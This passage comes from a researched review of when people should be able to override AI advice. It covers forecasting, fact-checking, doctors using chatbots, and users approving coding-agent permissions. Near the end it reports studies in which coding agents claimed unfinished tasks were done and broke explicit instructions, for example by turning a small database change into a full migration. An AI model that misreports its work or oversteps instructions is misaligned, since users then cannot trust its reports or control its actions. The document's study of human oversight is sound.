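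People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty drafts least often, and those who answered the what-if questions accepted them most often. The difference between these two groups was significant, but neither differed detectably from people who had no extra questions. Participants still rated the what-if questions as more helpful.

The group asked to look for assumptions also rejected the fewest good drafts, which would suggest they were better at telling good drafts from bad ones if the result held up. But in the paper's statistical model, which adjusts for differences between participants and tasks, this group was less accurate than the group with no questions. The model also reverses which tasks were harder, so someone may have swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. Until that is resolved, the experiment is weak evidence for either kind of question.

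### Showing how sure the AI is

If people knew which recommendations were doubtful, they could concentrate on those. The AI's stated confidence is a good guide only if it matches how often the AI is right. An AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time will lead people to follow it too often.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, avoided this problem in a fact-checking experiment. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and could look things up online. They also saw the probability that each statement was true, based on scores from GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment began in 2024. The researchers had grouped statements by the model's raw score and calculated the share of each group that was true. A displayed 80% meant that about 80% of statements with similar scores were true, so participants in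 effect saw the AI's record on similar cases.

Participants who saw these probabilities judged 72.3% of statements correctly, compared with 68.9% when they knew only what share of all statements was true. Participants did equally well (72.5%) with a simpler display that had three levels of probability. But following the AI every time would have led to correct judgments on 73.3% of statements.

The shortfall came from the cases where the AI was confident. When its probability was near 50%, participants were right about 62% of the time, so they clearly improved on the AI. When it was below about 33% or above 69%, they would have done better to adopt its answer. The display let them tell these cases apart, but they trusted their own information too much to take full advantage of it. A formula that optimally combined their stated probabilities with the AI's would have been right 75.3% of the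 time.

No group in the experiment saw only the AI's verdict, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from showing its confidence. Buçinca and colleagues made a similar comparison, and participants who saw a note such as "The AI is 60% confident" whenever the AI was unsure did no better than those who saw only the explanation. Confidence displays also made no detectable difference in the experiments pooled by Vaccaro and colleagues.

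A designer could try to correct for people's reluctance by exaggerating the AI's confidence, but Agarwal and colleagues point out that the benefit may wear off as people learn that the figures are inflated.

### Asking for the missing fact

An organisation can ask people for information the algorithm lacks instead of letting them change its forecast. Ibrahim, Kim and Tong (2021), in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms*, compare two questions whose answers become inputs to the algorithm. People are usually asked for their own forecast. The alternative is to ask them how much the algorithm should change its forecast to account for information that only they have. The paper calls this answer the private information adjustment.

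The second question helps because people are inconsistent. Suppose the café manager reads the same sales records as the algorithm and also knows about local events. If the manager forecasts sales directly, the forecast contains two errors, one from reading the records and one from judging the effect of an event. The software already has the records, so the first error adds only noise, which the software can't separate from the manager's private information. Asking only for the adjustment avoids the first error.

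In a simplified version of their model, let V be the variance of sales due to private information, and N the variance of the errors in the manager's answer. If the errors are random and the software gives the answer the best possible weight, the variance of the error that remains is

$$\frac{V \times N}{V + N}$$

Suppose private information typically moves sales by 20 cakes, so V is 400. The manager's typical error is 15 cakes in reading the records and 10 in judging the event. For a direct forecast, N is 225 + 100 = 325, and the final forecast is typically off by 13.4 cakes. For an adjustment, N is 100, and the final forecast is typically off by 8.9 cakes. Without the manager's input, the typical error would be 20 cakes.

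Ibrahim and colleagues prove in their models that a manager who always read the records the same way would do equally well with either question. They also show that the advantage of asking for the adjustment grows as people become less consistent with the data that both they and the algorithm have, and shrinks as they become less consistent in judging their private information. Their experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

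*Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* tested a similar idea on people who kept the final say. In its third experiment, participants were encouraged to stop averaging their prediction with the algorithm's and to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of private information. Prediction errors fell by 34%, compared with 25% when people were shown which facts the algorithm used. Of the measures so far, this has the clearest link to discrimination, because people are told to keep the algorithm's forecast when they have no private information.

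The café manager would benefit in the same way. In an ordinary week, the manager gives a hopeful 120 when asked for a forecast, but should answer "nothing" when asked what the algorithm is missing, which leaves the forecast at 100.

Software can also combine complete judgements from people and machines. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) describes a method that weights each judgement by its confidence, and reports that adding human judgements improved results in image classification and in forecasting neuroscience findings.

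If the software does the combining, though, people can no longer reject the result. They might then exaggerate their input to get the answer they want, a risk that Agarwal and colleagues raise about any system that asks for people's assessments first. Staff may also be less willing to use such a system. In the share-price experiment by Gubaydullina and colleagues, letting people influence one of the algorithm's inputs did not detectably raise uptake.

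### When a limit on adjustments does harm

Limiting how far people could adjust a model's forecasts protected accuracy in experiments where they knew nothing that the model didn't. But the same limit prevents someone who knows a decisive fact the model lacks from fully correcting the forecast.

Suppose the café's algorithm forecasts 100 cakes and the manager can change the forecast by at most 10. The manager wants to enter 150 in festival weeks and 120 in ordinary weeks, but the limit reduces both to 110.

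| | Festival week | Ordinary week |
|---|---|---|
| Actual sales | 160 | 95 |
| Error with free adjustment | 10 | 25 |
| Error with a limit of 10 | 50 | 15 |

The limit reduces the error by 10 cakes in an ordinary week and increases it by 40 in a festival week. If two weeks in ten have a festival, the average error is 22 cakes with or without the limit. The limit helps if festivals are less frequent than that and does harm if they are more frequent. It would start to do harm with fewer festivals if running out of cake on the busiest day costs more than having a few left over on quiet days.

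A better rule might allow only small changes, or none, unless the person names a specific fact that the algorithm lacks. For instance, a sales planner could enter a promotion and its dates, and the company could later check whether the promotion took place and whether the change helped. Dietvorst and colleagues did not test a rule like this, and planners under pressure might learn to invent reasons.

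### Dividing the cases

An organisation can also let the AI decide some cases alone and send the rest to people. Agarwal and colleagues tested this in the second stage of their experiment, in which about 2,000 people each worked under all five arrangements. In the divided versions, the AI decided cases where its probability was clearly high or low, and people decided the uncertain ones. When people could see the AI's probability, the AI decided all cases below about 33% or above 69%.

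| Arrangement | Correct | Human time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| People decide everything, without the AI's probability | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | None |
| Divided, people don't see the probability | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| Divided, people see the probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

The times are averages over all statements, including those nobody had to read. Dividing the cases more than halved the work and gave the best accuracy, 1.6 points above the AI alone and 2.6 above people who had the final say on every case. That accuracy was also close to the 75.3% that the best formula for combining human and AI judgements could have reached. Once the cases were divided, showing people the AI's probability made no detectable difference.

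Under this arrangement, people lose the power to override in exactly the cases where they had been using it badly. They also have less judging to do about when to trust the AI, because its record determines who decides. The researchers calculated that adapting the division of decisions to each person's skill would add little.

As AI improves, people can add less to its accuracy. The researchers estimated what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, if people responded to its probabilities as they had to GPT-4o's. With access to the web, Sol alone judged 86.4% of statements correctly. Giving people the final say on every statement would lower this to 83.0%. Dividing the statements between people and Sol would raise it only to 86.7%, with people deciding 13.9% of the statements, compared with 45.5% for GPT-4o. People would still be more accurate than Sol on the statements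 they decided, but usually only slightly.

The chest X-ray study, in which 227 radiologists gained nothing on average from the AI's predictions, reached a similar conclusion. Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023) quotes the abstract of an early version, which says that, unless radiologists' mistakes in using the AI can be corrected, it is best to give each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI help. The radiology researchers calculated this from the experiment's data but, as Agarwal and colleagues note, did not test their best arrangement in a second experiment.

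The AI's uncertainty doesn't always show where people can help. An algorithm that has no data on the street festival may forecast sales of 100 cakes with high confidence. If the café sends the manager only uncertain forecasts, nobody will correct that one.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, look for cases in which people know more than the algorithm. They group cases that look the same to the algorithm and test whether human judgement still predicts the outcome within a group. Suppose 200 patients have X-rays that the algorithm can't tell apart. If the patients a radiologist considers ill turn out to be ill more often than the others, the radiologist must be using something that the algorithm misses. In one X-ray task, human judgement could improve the predictions for nearly 30% of patients, and the method could identify those patients in advance.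 To use the method, a hospital needs past cases with both the radiologist's judgement and the true diagnosis.

### Can an organisation tell whether its overrides work?

Many companies know how often staff override an AI, but that rate is a poor measure of whether they do it well. Three offices could each receive 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations and override 30 of them, yet staff in the first might override mostly when the AI is wrong, while staff in the other two do no better than if they picked cases at random.

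| Office | AI errors | AI errors corrected | Good advice rejected | Final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, well-chosen overrides | 40 | 27 | 3 | 16 |
| Good AI, random overrides | 40 | 1 | 29 | 68 |
| Poor AI, random overrides | 200 | 6 | 24 | 218 |

All three have an override rate of 3%. The first office more than halves the AI's errors, while the other two add to them.

Records of real decisions are just as ambiguous. Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to rate prisoners' risk of reoffending, and they disagree with it in only 3.2% of cases, according to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite. Only 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. The officials may be showing automation bias, but if prisoners with lower ratings reoffend much less often, the system may still be picking out the riskiest group, and officials could be right to accept most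 of its ratings.

An organisation can check how well its staff rely on the AI by recording their judgements before they see the advice. With these judgements and the outcomes, it can work out how often staff abandon a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and how often they reject advice that would have corrected them. The order matters because, as experiments by Agudo and colleagues show, an opinion collected after the advice already reflects it. The experiments also suggest that asking first will not change final decisions much, though Schemmer and colleagues suspect that it makes people cling to their first answer. Asking first in only a random sample of cases would keep the extra work small.

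An organisation can test whether the advice improves decisions at all by withholding it in randomly chosen cases, as the Wisconsin bail trial did. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 10% to 8%, it would need about 3,200 cases with the advice and as many without it. The result wouldn't show whether staff should have the final say, which requires comparing their decisions with what the AI would have done alone.

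Comparing overrides with the original advice is easy when the outcome doesn't depend on the decision. A retailer can keep the original forecast for every product and later check whether the original or the changed version was closer to actual sales. It should check large and small changes separately, and increases and decreases separately, because the average can hide changes that regularly help. It should also examine forecasts that nobody changed, since a review of overrides alone will miss the errors that staff accepted. Courts and employers can't make the same comparison directly, because they don't see how detained defendants or rejected applicants would have behaved.

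Planting known errors in an AI's advice makes it possible to test people's reliance without waiting for outcomes. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes secretly altering some of the advice to see whether people notice, much as companies send fake scam emails to their own staff. In one example, an AI drafts replies to patients' emails, and the drill tests whether doctors catch a medical mistake before sending a reply. The organisation would first decide what kind of error to plant and assess the risk. Afterwards, it would make sure that no faulty advice had caused harm, explain the drill to participants, and offer warnings or training where needed.

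The risks depend on the setting. Hunter and colleagues would let some doctors suspend drills, and would never run one in a live nuclear command system. They also expect drills could make staff anxious, or so suspicious that they reject good advice. Their paper is a proposal, so it has no results showing that drills improve decisions.

A drill that counts only missed errors would reward people who reject everything, so the organisation should also measure how often the same people reject sound advice. The planted errors need to resemble the AI's real ones, but an AI instructed to mislead may produce mistakes that are easier or harder to spot than those it makes by accident. A manager should not conclude much from one person's failure, because someone who catches 80% of errors still has a 67% chance of missing at least one of five.

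## Do the findings hold for chatbots and for AI agents that act?

Most of the AI advisors in these experiments produced a number or a label, such as a percentile or a risk score, whereas a chatbot built on a language model writes an argument. People decide when to consult the chatbot, can ask it to explain or reconsider, and can ignore anything it writes, so they have complete override power from the start.

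*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons why people may rely too much on language models. The models write fluently and confidently even when the content is wrong, their citations make the text look like expert work, and they tend to agree with the user. A chatbot will also attempt almost any task, so good answers on one subject may give people unwarranted confidence in its answers on another. By contrast, a retailer's forecasting software does only one job, and planners can learn where it tends to be wrong.

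People who know something an AI advisor doesn't can tell a chatbot and get revised advice. The café manager who knew about a street festival could only overrule the sales algorithm, but could tell a chatbot about the festival and get a new forecast. This works less well if people pass on their conclusions along with their facts. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) warns that a diagnosis suggested by a doctor can reappear in the model's answer as if the model had reached it independently. A doctor who takes that agreement as confirmation counts the same evidence twice, as the radiologists did with the AI's X-ray predictions.

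Reliance on a chatbot is also harder to measure because, as Ibrahim and colleagues point out, an answer can be partly right or concern a personal choice with no agreed right answer. They also searched a public database of 1,339 AI incidents and found that over-reliance accounted for a steady share of them over the past decade. This shows that over-reliance does harm, but not how common it is, because nobody reports when following the AI went well. Experiments on questions with known answers are more informative, and many come from medicine.

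### Doctors with chatbots

In the 2025 trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a model much weaker than today's. For a random half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

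Doctors with error-free recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those who received some faulty ones. Neither the training nor the freedom to ignore the chatbot fully protected doctors from its errors. But they didn't follow it blindly. If the three cases with faulty advice account for the whole difference, and were no harder than the rest, the doctors still got more than half of them right. No group worked without the chatbot, so the trial can't show whether partly wrong advice is worse than none.

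In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 doctors working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. For each question, they saw the AI's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported it, and could then change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

The doctors could partly tell good advice from bad. They switched to the AI's answer in 64.3% of the cases where it was right and they had been wrong, and kept their own answer in 64.6% of the cases where they were right and the AI was wrong. The two rates total 129%, compared with 101.5% for the people who judged hotel reviews without highlights. Chanda and colleagues then divided the cases by what the doctors thought of the sources.

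| Doctor's view of the sources | Adopted the AI's right answer | Kept own right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supported the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |
| None did | 17 of 50 (34%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The researchers stress the danger in the first row, where doctors who thought a source supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own right one. But this happened in only 15 cases, and the researchers did not vary the sources at random. A doctor already inclined to accept an answer may have judged its sources generously, despite instructions to judge them separately.

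Relying on the sources was also reasonable. Among the disagreements in the table, the AI was right 84% of the time when the doctor saw support and 67% when the doctor saw none. But the doctors would have scored higher by adopting its answer in both situations. The paper's counts imply that the AI alone was right in 644 of the 736 cases, or 87.5%. The doctors corrected 31 of its 92 errors but ended up wrong in 67 of the cases it had got right, so they finished at 82.6%.

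Other trials have had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which access to GPT-4 did not detectably improve doctors' diagnoses, although GPT-4 did well by itself. In another, doctors with GPT-4 managed patients' care better than those without it, but took longer and did not clearly beat GPT-4 alone. In a 2026 trial, doctors improved whether the AI was used as a first or a second opinion, but again did not clearly beat the AI alone.

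These trials fit the pooled results, in which people do better with a stronger advisor's help but worse than the advisor would alone. However, tests based on written cases put doctors at a disadvantage, because in a clinic they can examine the patient and notice things that nobody has typed into the chatbot.

### A quiz with AI teammates

People did much better in a quiz tournament that Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026) ran for *AI, Take the Wheel*. Twenty-three experienced players competed in nine teams, with 16 AI systems available as teammates. For some questions, a team first agreed on an answer without help. It then saw the answers of its two AIs, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and settled on a final answer.

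The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time. An AI picked at random from a team's two was right 59.4% of the time, and at least one of the two was right 77.6% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, which is more often than if they had always followed whichever AI was right. Teams failed to use the AI's help in 3.9% of the cases where it could have corrected them, and gave up a right answer for an AI's wrong one in 1.7%. The 3.9% figure may be too low. It is hard to reconcile with the paper's report that teams switched only 82% of the time when both AIs gave the same right answer.

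These teams were weaker than their AIs and still improved on them, contrary to the pooled pattern. The question writers had aimed for questions on which people and AI would fail in different places. Quiz answers are also fairly easy to check, since a player who can't recall a name may recognise it on seeing it. The players also kept seeing how their AIs performed. When the two AIs disagreed, teams picked the right one more often as the tournament went on, rising from 27% to 75% of cases.

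When one AI shared a team's wrong answer and the other AI had the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, but a two-to-one majority is a decent reason to keep an answer, and the figure covers only cases where the majority was wrong. To tell bias from bad luck, we'd need to know how often such majorities were right.

When people and AI disagreed, using the AIs' confidence scores to choose an answer worked about as well as chance. Explanations that cited specific clues in the question were more useful, and teams that saw them gave up wrong answers 12% more often. But players tended to trust explanations that quoted or resembled the question's wording, although coherent reasoning was a better sign that the answer was right.

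### When the AI acts

In another part of the tournament, the AIs could answer for their team without asking, and a wrong answer could cost points. The team's only control was to mute an AI in advance. One team did so after its AI answered "Willy Wonka", with 90% confidence, to a question about Christ. Muting raised the scores of eight of the nine teams, but 73% of muting decisions came later than would have been best in hindsight.

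AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as giving advice, raise the same problem at work. A coding agent edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. The programmer may have to approve each action, or may let the agent run and interrupt it when something looks wrong. Some agents offer less control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) found that two browser agents gave users no way to step in during a task, and that only five of 30 agents had a mode for watching critical actions live.

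A permission prompt gives the user a veto over a single action. The pooled laboratory studies contain almost nothing on vetoes, so most of the evidence comes from usage records. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users of Claude Code, its coding agent, approve 97% of permission prompts.

Many stop looking at the prompts altogether. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users let the agent approve all its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns instead of 5%. (A turn is the stretch of work between the user's message and the agent's next stop.)

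*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides figures from outside the company. It covers almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs, most of them using Claude Code. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of turns, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure.

### Have people stopped paying attention?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they approve. A 97% approval rate could be a sign of this fatigue, but careful users could approve just as often if their agents rarely proposed anything harmful.

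Figures from OpenAI suggest that good reasons to refuse an agent's request are rare. The company's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area where it can act without permission. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes an illustrative 10,000 actions from the company's own use, 720 of which would have required a person's approval. A second AI reviewed those 720 and refused seven. A person who spent ten seconds reading each request would need two hours to find the same seven. In four of the seven cases, the agent then found a safer way to continue without anyone's help.

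An experiment by Anthropic offers better evidence of inattention. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Once per session, it replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The comparison leaves out how often people and the automated check refused safe commands, so we can't judge how well either distinguished safe commands from unsafe ones. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose, since they were working in a test environment. But low stakes don't explain why refusals became rarer as sessions went on. The most likely reason is fatigue or habit, unless the less careful testers got through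 more prompts.

Programmers' own accounts also suggest inattention. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Even among people who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% did so. The figure was 70% among people who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents and 43% among those who didn't, and the gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much people used agents. People who gave their agents more freedom did not compensate with closer review or more safeguards.

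Anthropic prefers another explanation, that experienced users move from approving every step to watching and stepping in. This could be a sensible use of attention. Only 0.8% of the actions agents took through Anthropic's developer interface seemed irreversible, so people could usually repair a mistake. Users also pay closer attention when there is a real decision to make, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of its permission requests.

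But the rise in interruptions is weak support for this explanation. Experienced users still let 91% of turns run without interruption, and The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that they don't intervene much more often than beginners. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 57% said they watched the agent's output and stepped in when needed.

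When people step in, they mostly do so to keep the agent on task. In the same survey, 65% had intervened because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back about equally often whether or not the agent wrote all the code. But when the agent wrote practically all of the code, it introduced 0.47 security flaws per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote everything. The two kinds of project may differ in other ways, but the result suggests that frequent corrections don't catch problems users can't see.

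On this evidence, many people barely read permission prompts, and watching the agent protects them better against wasted work than against dangerous commands, because a command that deletes a database may finish before anyone can interrupt it. It would make sense to require approval only for the few actions that are hard to undo, so that each prompt is more likely to deserve attention. OpenAI follows a similar principle in *Running Codex safely*, and 65% of the programmers surveyed wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical code. None of these studies randomly assigned people to approve actions or watch the agent, so we don't know which would prevent more harm. Watching may also work less well outside software, where people can't run the result to see whether it works.

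### As the AI gets better

A user with the final say improves on the AI only by correcting more errors than they add. This gets harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to overturn. To improve on an AI that is right 80% of the time, users must be more than four times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to overturn a right one. They must be more than 19 times as likely if the AI is right 95% of the time, and more than 99 times as likely if it is right 99% of the time.

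The doctors in the dermatology study corrected 34% of the AI's errors and spoiled 10% of its right answers, a ratio of a little over three. Because the AI was right 87.5% of the time, they needed a ratio of seven to match its accuracy. At the same rates, they would have improved on any AI that was right less than about 76% of the time. The required ratio rises with the AI's accuracy, which is why giving users the final say appeared to lower accuracy so much in the fact-checking projection for GPT-5.6 Sol.

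The share of errors that users catch will probably change as AI improves, because a better AI may stop making the obvious errors first. Suppose an old AI makes 60 obvious errors and 40 subtle ones in 1,000 cases. The user catches 90% of the obvious errors and 20% of the subtle ones, and changes 2% of the right answers to wrong ones. A new AI makes only the 40 subtle errors, and the user is as careful as before.

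| | Old AI | New AI |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by the AI alone | 100 | 40 |
| Errors the user corrects | 62 | 8 |
| Right answers the user spoils | 18 | 19 |
| Errors in the final decisions | 56 | 51 |

The user's corrections nearly halve the number of errors with the old AI but add 11 errors with the new one. The final decisions therefore barely improve, even though the new AI makes 60% fewer errors than the old one. This comparison assumes that the user checks both AIs equally carefully, but users would probably put in less effort if they rarely found an error.

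Programmers already struggle to spot subtle errors. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 51% said it was hard to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the amount of code agents write. In *Hedwig* (2026), 13 of 21 experienced users named subtle bugs that pass review as a main worry. *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026) cites a study in which developers often relied on test results because the code was hard to review. That helps only with errors the tests cover.

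In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of such a change in 20,574 real coding sessions. They used a language model to find episodes in which a user objected to something the agent had done, and human reviewers confirmed 93% of a sample. The rate of these episodes fell over time, but a growing share involved an agent misreporting its own work, such as by saying a task was finished when it wasn't. False reports are harder to notice than crashes. The method misses errors that users didn't notice or mention, so the falling rate could reflect better agents, less attentive users or both.

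### What only the user knows

The calculation above assumes that the AI and the user are trying to find the same right answer. With an agent, the right result depends partly on what the user wants, and the user may be the only person who knows. Even an agent that is excellent at programming can guess wrong about this. In the sessions studied by Tang and colleagues, 27% of the episodes involved an agent misreading the user's intent. In 44% of those, the request had left out something important. One user asked an agent to split a long list into pages, wanting separate pages to click through, but the agent built a list that kept loading as the user scrolled.

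Users often intervene for this kind of reason. Anthropic reports that the most common reason for interrupting Claude Code was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 5% of interruptions changed the requirements partway through. The 39% of plans that users reject may also include many that were technically sound but not what the users had in mind. Counting such changes as failures to follow a more accurate advisor would be wrong.

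Users would have to correct fewer wrong guesses if agents asked before acting. Anthropic says Claude Code asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In the logs Baumann and colleagues studied, however, Claude Code asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted it. The two samples cover different users and periods, which may explain the difference.

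An agent may not do what the user wants even when the request is complete. Tang and colleagues found that the most common problem was an agent breaking an explicit instruction, which happened in 38% of episodes. One user asked for a small database change to allow empty values in a single column, and the agent expanded it into a full migration. The share of episodes in which agents broke instructions grew over time, even as the overall rate of problems fell. In 91% of the cases where the logs showed that a problem had been fixed, the user had to correct the agent explicitly.

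## What does the right to override provide besides accuracy?

When an admissions officer or a judge can override an AI advisor, that power may matter to them, to the person whose life the decision affects, and to whoever must answer for the result, even if it doesn't improve accuracy. A programmer who overrules a coding agent, by contrast, is usually deciding about their own work.

### Control for its own sake

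Being able to change a model's forecasts made people more satisfied with the process in Dietvorst and colleagues' Study 3. In the Swiss experiment, it made people more confident, although their forecasts got slightly worse. Some of them may have wrongly believed that their changes helped, but people also seem to value choosing for its own sake. Sunstein and Gaffe give the examples of finding one's own way instead of using an app, planning a holiday, and picking individual shares instead of buying a fund. They also cite *The Intrinsic Value of Choice*, a 2017 paper by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues on people's tendency to "under-delegate", or keep decisions they would do better to hand over.

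Someone who enjoys navigating and arrives five minutes late hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because the pleasure may be worth five minutes to them and nobody else is worse off. But when an admissions officer enjoys correcting a model, the applicants suffer from any errors. The officer's enjoyment is a weak reason to accept worse decisions about other people, though it is a real benefit.

Employers may not have to choose between satisfaction and accuracy, because people in Study 3 were about as satisfied when they could make limited changes as when they could make unlimited ones.

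It is less clear whether control that has no effect would satisfy people. When Zysk and colleagues gave people settings that secretly did nothing, those people seemed to follow the recommendations more closely, but that measures reliance rather than comfort. Both experiments were short, and someone who used dummy settings every day might discover that they did nothing. Until then, they would believe they had shaped decisions they had no influence over, which is a bad position if one of those decisions goes wrong.

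### The people on the receiving end

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites research in which people saw algorithmic decisions as less fair and less trustworthy than human ones, and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. Protesters against such algorithms have carried signs reading "Families over Algorithms".

Some of this distrust may fade as algorithms become familiar. In the experiment by Tariq and colleagues, participants took an admissions algorithm's errors more seriously than a human officer's, but the gap shrank by more than half when participants had read that algorithms normally did the job. People don't always trust human officials either. Green notes that the public often wants to limit officials' discretion because it allows biased or arbitrary treatment.

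Comparing a human with an algorithm doesn't show how people see a decision that an algorithm recommends and a human approves. Participants in the Swiss experiment thought a human should usually stay involved in important decisions, but none of them had just been turned down by an algorithm.

Suppose a university tells a rejected applicant that an admissions officer made the decision. The applicant will probably imagine someone reading the essay. If the officer approved 200 of an AI's recommendations that afternoon without opening a file, the applicant may accept the decision only because they falsely believe someone reviewed their application. A survey would record this as greater legitimacy. The applicant has a better reason to accept the decision if the officer considered the case and could have changed the result.

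### Who takes the blame?

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) analysed several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and the media coverage of them. A moral crumple zone is a person who gets blamed for what a system did despite having little control over it. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator. This shifting of blame can be intentional or unintentional.

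Override power makes it easier for an organisation to blame the operator for a mistake, because it can say that the operator was free to stop it. The University of Miami School of Law's *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* summarises Elish's objection that a "human in the loop" is supposed to guarantee that human judgement can always prevail, but in practice people and machines share control in more complicated ways.

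Green describes how Detroit police wrongfully arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system matched him to a suspect. The police chief and the companies that produced the system blamed the officers' investigation, and the detective and the commanding officer faced discipline. Green accepts that they could have investigated more thoroughly. But the department's leaders had chosen a tool that, by the chief's own admission, was wrong 96% of the time.

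Even careful officers would struggle with a tool like that. Suppose they check 100 matches, 96 of them wrong, and catch 90% of the wrong ones without rejecting any of the four right ones. About ten wrong matches would remain with the four right ones, so roughly 70% of the people they pursued would be innocent.

Experiments suggest that using a machine can sometimes shield people from blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (2021), an experiment at a German university, participants could raise or cut the pay of someone who had either caused an outcome personally or delegated the task to a machine or another human. When the outcome was bad, people who had delegated to a machine escaped some of the blame, but those who had delegated to a human did not. People delegated to machines and humans about equally often, though, so avoiding blame doesn't seem to have been their main motive.

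An AI that only advises may offer less protection from blame, because a person still makes the choice. *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) asked people to judge decision-makers who had followed or defied advice to act selfishly or generously. When decision-makers followed the advice, participants shifted slightly less responsibility to an AI advisor than to a human one. For generous advice, the difference was about a tenth of a standard deviation. When decision-makers defied the advice, its source made no detectable difference to responsibility. Participants punished decision-makers who followed an AI no more than those who followed a human.

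The power to override may therefore expose users to more blame. An official who hands a decision to a machine can blame the machine, but one who could have rejected its advice has made the decision personally. This is conjecture, because the two experiments differed in many other ways and neither varied whether people could override.

### How blame distorts overrides

Someone who fears blame may override too rarely or too often even if they judge the advice correctly. Suppose a caseworker has to choose between two answers. To make as few mistakes as possible, they should override the AI when they believe its answer is less than 50% likely to be right.

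Now let B<sub>F</sub> be the blame for following advice that turns out to be wrong, and B<sub>O</sub> the blame for rejecting advice that turns out to be right. A caseworker who wants to minimise expected blame will override when

$$p \times B_O < (1-p) \times B_F \quad\text{or}\quad p < \frac{B_F}{B_F+B_O}$$

If a mistaken override brings three times as much blame as following bad advice, the threshold for following the AI falls to 25%. A caseworker who thinks the AI has a 40% chance of being right will then follow it, even though it is probably wrong in their view. This would look like automation bias in the records, but reminding the caseworker to check the advice wouldn't help, because they already doubt it.

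If the organisation blames caseworkers three times as much for following the AI's wrong advice as for overriding its correct advice, they will accept advice only if it has at least a 75% chance of being right. They will then reject advice that has a 70% chance of being right.

Real organisations may create the first kind of pressure unintentionally. Albright attributed the effect of Kentucky's bail recommendations to the protection from blame they gave judges, and Sunstein and Gaffe mention employees who defer to an algorithm's projections to avoid personal consequences if the figures are wrong. Some agencies require written reasons or a supervisor's approval for an override, and Green lists such rules among the measures researchers should evaluate. These rules may prevent careless overrides, but if agreeing with the algorithm requires no explanation, they also give staff a reason to agree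 when they shouldn't.

Blame also depends on which mistakes become visible, and a mistaken release is easier to see than a mistaken detention. Green cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges often overrode recommendations to release people. Fear of a visible mistake could explain these overrides, but it isn't the main influence on judges everywhere. The judges in Angelova and colleagues' study released more than half of the defendants whom the algorithm would have detained.

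### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

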